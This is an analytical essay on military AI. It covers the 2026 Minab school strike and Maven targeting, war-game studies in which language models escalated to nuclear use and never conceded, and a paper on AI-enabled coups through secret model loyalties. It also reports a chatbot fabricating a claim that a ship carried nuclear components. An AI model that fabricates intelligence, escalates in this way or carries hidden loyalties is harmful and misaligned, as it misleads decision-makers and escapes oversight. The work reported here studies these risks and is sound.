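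On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Nobody disputes the strike, but the death tolls differ. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives 156 dead, including 120 children. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults, according to Egypt Independent. The school's block also contained buildings used by the Revolutionary Guards' navy, which Just Security describes as a lawful military target.

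There is strong evidence that the missiles were American. The military's early inquiry pointed to a US missile, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. President Trump told reporters in March that Iran had struck the school, and his government has not accepted responsibility.

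Most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from officials who spoke anonymously about an internal Pentagon review. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises what they told Bloomberg. American databases still listed the compound as a military site, although the school had apparently been walled off by 2017 and a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. Staff entered the site into Maven with other candidate targets, and the software recommended it for the first day. Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated records, though it is unclear why.

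A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence that its software failed. Two people familiar with the company's Pentagon contracts said the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data.

As of early December, more than nine months after the strike, the Pentagon does not appear to have released its findings. Investigators gave them to US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, in April. In May the head of the command described the investigation as "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school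 strike*. In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly told staff to withhold the report until at least after the 3 November elections, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). An official gave Egypt Independent a different reason for the delay, saying that the failures went back years and needed further study. O'Connor found the report still unreleased on 26 November.

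### How long officers had to check a target

Bloomberg's sources said the pace of the first day left less time for extra checks. Nobody has published how many people checked the targets, so any estimate of the time per target is only illustrative. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) provides a starting figure for such an estimate. In exercises with Maven, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the Iraq war.

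Suppose the staff work in two 12-hour shifts, with half on duty at any time, and only check targets. They have 1,000 targets to check in 24 hours.

| Total staff | Working hours available | Time per target with one checker | Time for each of two checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 240 | 14 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 100 | 1,200 | 72 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 2,000 | 24,000 | 24 hours | 12 hours |

A checker could have found the mistake at Minab by looking at a recent satellite image or searching the web, since the school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. If that took ten minutes, one member of a team of 20 would barely have had time to do it. If two people had to check each target independently, neither would have had time. Army leaders hope eventually to make 1,000 such decisions an hour, which would give ten people on duty 36 seconds for each.

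Cuts to specialist staff further reduced the time available for each target. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, according to Bloomberg's sources. If each member worked one 12-hour shift, ten people could have spent about seven minutes on each of the 1,000 targets, and one person 43 seconds. Nobody from any of the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched.

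A president who demands an overwhelming first day of strikes helps decide how long officers can spend on each target. The president may never realize this, because the time available depends on staffing tables set several levels below.

### Did speed cause the mistake?

Some people familiar with the campaign say that it did not. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the compound was probably on a list that analysts had built over decades and military lawyers had checked. People would also have reviewed it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the attack. On that account, the 1,000 targets were mostly old ones, and the staff had much longer than a day. Two extra days would give the team of 20 another 29 minutes per target. Officials likewise told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

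Outdated records also led to disasters long before Maven. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, partly because military databases still showed it at its former address. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) cites research that traced half of all incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan to misidentified targets. She blames the Pentagon's process for choosing targets, and Hegseth for closing the offices that had worked to improve it.

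These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. An old record put the school on the list, an error that could have happened without AI. Officials involved in the review later told Bloomberg that haste and misplaced trust in Maven had removed chances to catch it. Their account should carry more weight than those from March, which came out within three weeks of the strike, but it is still second-hand. Speed was probably a contributing cause, and it would have mattered less if a few more people had been checking.

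The strategic harm goes beyond one strike. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of attacks with victory. By July, the head of Central Command had reportedly warned Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still attacking American forces and shipping in November. The same commander maintains that the United States achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. If he is right, Maven helped win the campaign Trump ordered, but Trump could not use it to determine whether that campaign would end the war.

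Leaders could at least require officers to pause and investigate after a disaster. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus, objects that no American rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Such a pause would be a military disadvantage in the first week of a war. A narrower rule could suspend only attacks on sites whose records were as old as the one for Minab, so most of the campaign would continue.

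### War games with language models

A false belief about a target can also start a war with another country. In September, Torpey said an American special operations analyst had used a chatbot to study a Chinese-flagged ship in the Middle East. The chatbot generated a false claim that the ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran, and American forces nearly boarded it.

Researchers cannot experiment with real crises, so they test language models in war games. Kenneth Payne of King's College London published one such study, *AI Arms and Influence*, in February 2026. He put OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash in charge of fictional nuclear-armed states in crises modelled on the Cold War. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

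On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move and then chose a public signal and an action. The two could differ, so a model could signal restraint while preparing an attack. The actions formed a ladder of about 30 steps, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne also built in accidents that made some actions more violent than the model had chosen, and these accidents occurred in 86% of the games.

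The models used battlefield nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. In about three-quarters of the games, they threatened strategic nuclear attack, though full strategic war was rare. No model chose any of the ladder's eight options for yielding, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender, even when it was losing. At most, a model reduced the violence for a while. Threats more often led the rival to escalate than to back down. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply as a deadline approached.

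Older models had shown a similar tendency in a different game. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, each playing all eight countries in a simulated world for 14 turns. All five escalated to some degree, often in sudden jumps that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear attacks. A version of GPT-4 without safety training was the most violent.

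### What the games show about real command

Chance is unlikely to explain Payne's result. If his 21 games were independent, a result of 20 out of 21 would fit a true rate anywhere from about 76% to almost 100%. But that rate applies only to the models, instructions and escalation ladder he used, so it does not estimate how often a real crisis would go nuclear. A model in a text game loses nothing when a city is destroyed, and its training data contains many stories in which crises get worse.

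War games with human players share some of the same artificial conditions, so they are a useful comparison. Reid Pauly studied American games from 1958 to 1972 in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) and found that officials and officers were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even in a game. The scenarios differed from Payne's, so the contrast proves little by itself.

Lamparth and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test in *Human vs. Machine*. They gave 214 national security experts, working in teams, a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had language models simulate the same teams. The models and the experts agreed on many broad choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and their behaviour changed considerably when the scenario or instructions changed. When the models simulated the team's discussion first, the simulated experts hardly disagreed. That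 would be a serious fault in a presidential adviser, because leaders meet with advisers largely to hear objections.

A language model would be more likely to influence decisions about war by drafting options for leaders than by making the decisions itself. No government has announced that it lets a model make such decisions. A president's staff might ask a model for six responses to a naval clash and get none that includes a concession. The president would still decide, and every order would still pass through the proper chain of command, but the list would leave out one of the least damaging ways to end the crisis.

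Governments can test for this fault before a crisis. Staff could give a model 100 past and invented crises, count how often it proposes a concession, and then repeat the test with a deadline added. They would need to retest after each update, because Payne's three models differed from one another and newer models have since replaced them. His games give governments good reason to run such tests, but they can't reliably predict how the next model will behave.

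### Machines that would not refuse an order

The dangers in Iran and in Payne's games come from leaders who have too little control over what officers and software do. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, considers the danger of a leader who has too much control. The argument starts from the fact that nobody has ever seized or kept power alone. Even a dictator needs soldiers, police officers and officials, any of whom may refuse orders.

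AI could take over a growing share of soldiers' work. A soldier may refuse an order because of his conscience, his family or what he knows of the law, but the people who train and instruct an AI system determine whom it obeys. If a head of government could make military AI loyal to him personally, he would no longer need soldiers' cooperation. Davidson and his co-authors add that he would not have to replace a whole army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other units stayed in barracks.

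A hypothetical example shows why independent refusals matter. A president needs five battalions to occupy the capital, and each commander has a one-in-three chance of refusing. If the commanders decide independently, the chance that all five obey is (2/3)⁵, or about 13%. If one AI model runs all five battalions and has the same one-in-three chance of refusing, they all obey or all refuse, and the chance that they obey rises to 67%. A president who can have the model retrained may raise that chance close to 100%. Real commanders watch one another, so their decisions are never fully independent, but each of them still has to give the order.

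The paper also warns that a developer or official could give a model a secret loyalty that testers fail to notice. It adds that a small group could keep the most capable models for itself and use them to plan a coup, break into computer networks or design weapons while everyone else worked with weaker ones.

South Korea provides strong recent evidence that soldiers' refusal to obey matters. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. Some commanders did not carry out orders to drag out the legislators, and many soldiers moved slowly. Within hours, 190 members voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited the citizens who had resisted and the soldiers and police officers who had carried out their orders passively. Yoon was an elected civilian and the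 lawful commander-in-chief, so a machine designed only to obey the head of the executive would have carried out the order to remove the legislators.

Measures that protect a state against rogue officers can increase the danger from a rogue president. Examples include a lock whose code only the president holds and a rule that no supplier may switch off a deployed model. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want military AI to obey the law instead of a person, and to refuse to help with a coup. They also want independent auditors to look for hidden loyalties, and governments to buy from several developers so that no single model runs all the forces.

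These remedies have drawbacks. Someone must decide within minutes what the law requires, and a model that wrongly refused a lawful order would weaken positive control in a real war. A rule limited to operations inside the country would be easier to apply. Armed machines could stay locked there unless a second person, whom the president cannot dismiss, also approved their release. The armed forces could still act at full speed abroad, where they need it most.

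Sceptics can point out that no state has a force like this. A drone can kill people in a square, but it cannot yet search a ministry, guard prisoners for a month or make tax officials go to work. The thousands of people who fuel, arm and repair the machines can refuse too. Many elected leaders have also gained near-total power without using soldiers, by filling courts and election offices with supporters.

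Those are good reasons to doubt that such a coup is close, but weaker reasons to delay controls. Each job that passes to a machine removes somebody who might have refused, and a leader who already commanded an obedient force would have little reason to accept limits on it. Governments therefore cannot wait for a case to study before they act, as they can with the risks of speed.

### The case against heavy control

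People who want faster adoption of AI argue that delay also kills. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed the Pentagon's Maven project, recalled that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said that in the Iran war, AI cut the time needed to warn American aircrews of new threats from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. If a pilot were shot down and killed during the longer wait, slow adoption would have contributed to the death, but no investigation would record it as a cause.

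Slow approval of AI tools could also endanger civilians. Albergotti thinks software that compared old and new satellite images could have detected the school at Minab. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* also presents AI as a way to close such gaps. After the strike, Palantir added features to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work says they have already caught some anomalies. If a ministry took two years to approve those features, its officers would spend that time relying on old maps.

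Slow approval can also delay repairs. Probasco describes how the 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven in 90-day cycles, with soldiers and programmers in the same exercises. When the soldiers noticed that changes in the weather had made an algorithm less accurate, the programmers could quickly improve it. If every change had needed six months of review in Washington, the soldiers would have worked with the less accurate version for two more cycles.

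Central approval also overloads the people at the top. A defence secretary who reviewed just one in ten of the first day's targets in Iran, at ten minutes each, would have needed almost 17 hours. If a tired minister approves the last 50 without reading them, that approval adds very little control.

Advocates of delegation often cite Lyndon Johnson, who picked bombing targets in North Vietnam over Tuesday lunches with his advisers. Many Air Force officers blamed these lunches for a slow and timid campaign. But Johnson feared that a careless attack would bring China into the war, as had happened in Korea, and the officers were less well placed to weigh that risk.

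The most serious danger is paralysis. If one leader makes every decision, an enemy may defeat an otherwise intact army by killing or isolating that leader. Even without such an attack, tight control can ruin an army's performance, as Caitlin Talmadge shows in *The Dictator's Army* (2015). Saddam Hussein feared a coup, so he kept decisions in Baghdad and limited his officers' training and their contact with one another. His army fought badly against Iran for years, then improved markedly after 1986, when he loosened those controls for part of the force.

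To prepare for the loss of its leaders, Iran had long organised the Revolutionary Guards into provincial commands that were meant to keep fighting without orders from Tehran. An attack killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day of the 2026 war, yet Iranian forces were still fighting almost nine months later. Delegation probably helps explain this, although Iran's size, its hidden missiles and the quick succession of Khamenei's son may also have mattered. Delegation may also make it harder for a new leader who wants peace to stop the fighting.

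This evidence counts strongly against requiring leaders to approve each action, but less against rules that leaders set in advance. Saddam restricted his officers to protect himself, which is different from requiring that a drone be tested before soldiers depend on it. A state can also avoid paralysis by authorizing commanders in advance to act in a defined emergency, as Eisenhower did.

Faster adoption alone would not have saved the school either. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon and the State Department on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features that protect civilians, so they do not get them. Palantir could add such features within months if somebody wanted them. Leaders who require them in the original contract exercise more control, and spend far less time doing so, than leaders who ask to see every target.

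### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can change it cheaply but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, factories, budgets and habits have grown up around it, so changing it is slow and expensive. American nuclear weapons in Europe, for example, went at least eight years without effective locks.

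Maven has followed the same course more quickly. In 2017 it was a small project to sort drone video, and the Pentagon could have ended it with little disruption. Few people could have predicted then that officers would expect it to catch errors in an old database. By May 2025 it had more than 20,000 users, and CSIS estimates that about 80,000 people now use it. NATO allies have it too. The Pentagon requested $2.3 billion in fiscal 2027 for Maven and a related system for coordinating attacks. An official who wanted to suspend Maven today would have to explain how commands around the world should plan operations without it.

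The dilemma does not justify doing nothing early on. Collingridge thought governments should accept that they will make mistakes, and so prefer technologies whose faults they can discover quickly and correct cheaply. For military AI, that could mean holding regular drills in the old procedure, storing data in a form that another company's software can read, and giving contracts an end date. Each of these measures costs money in peacetime and slows adoption a little, but together they would let a minister order a pause that officers could carry out.

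Collingridge's advice is hardest to follow in wartime, when a system seems most useful and leaders have the least patience for doubts. On 9 March 2026, nine days after the strike on Minab, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg wrote that Maven would become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget. Investigators had not yet established what went wrong in the strike. Feinberg could have funded Maven for one more year and made its permanent status depend on their findings.
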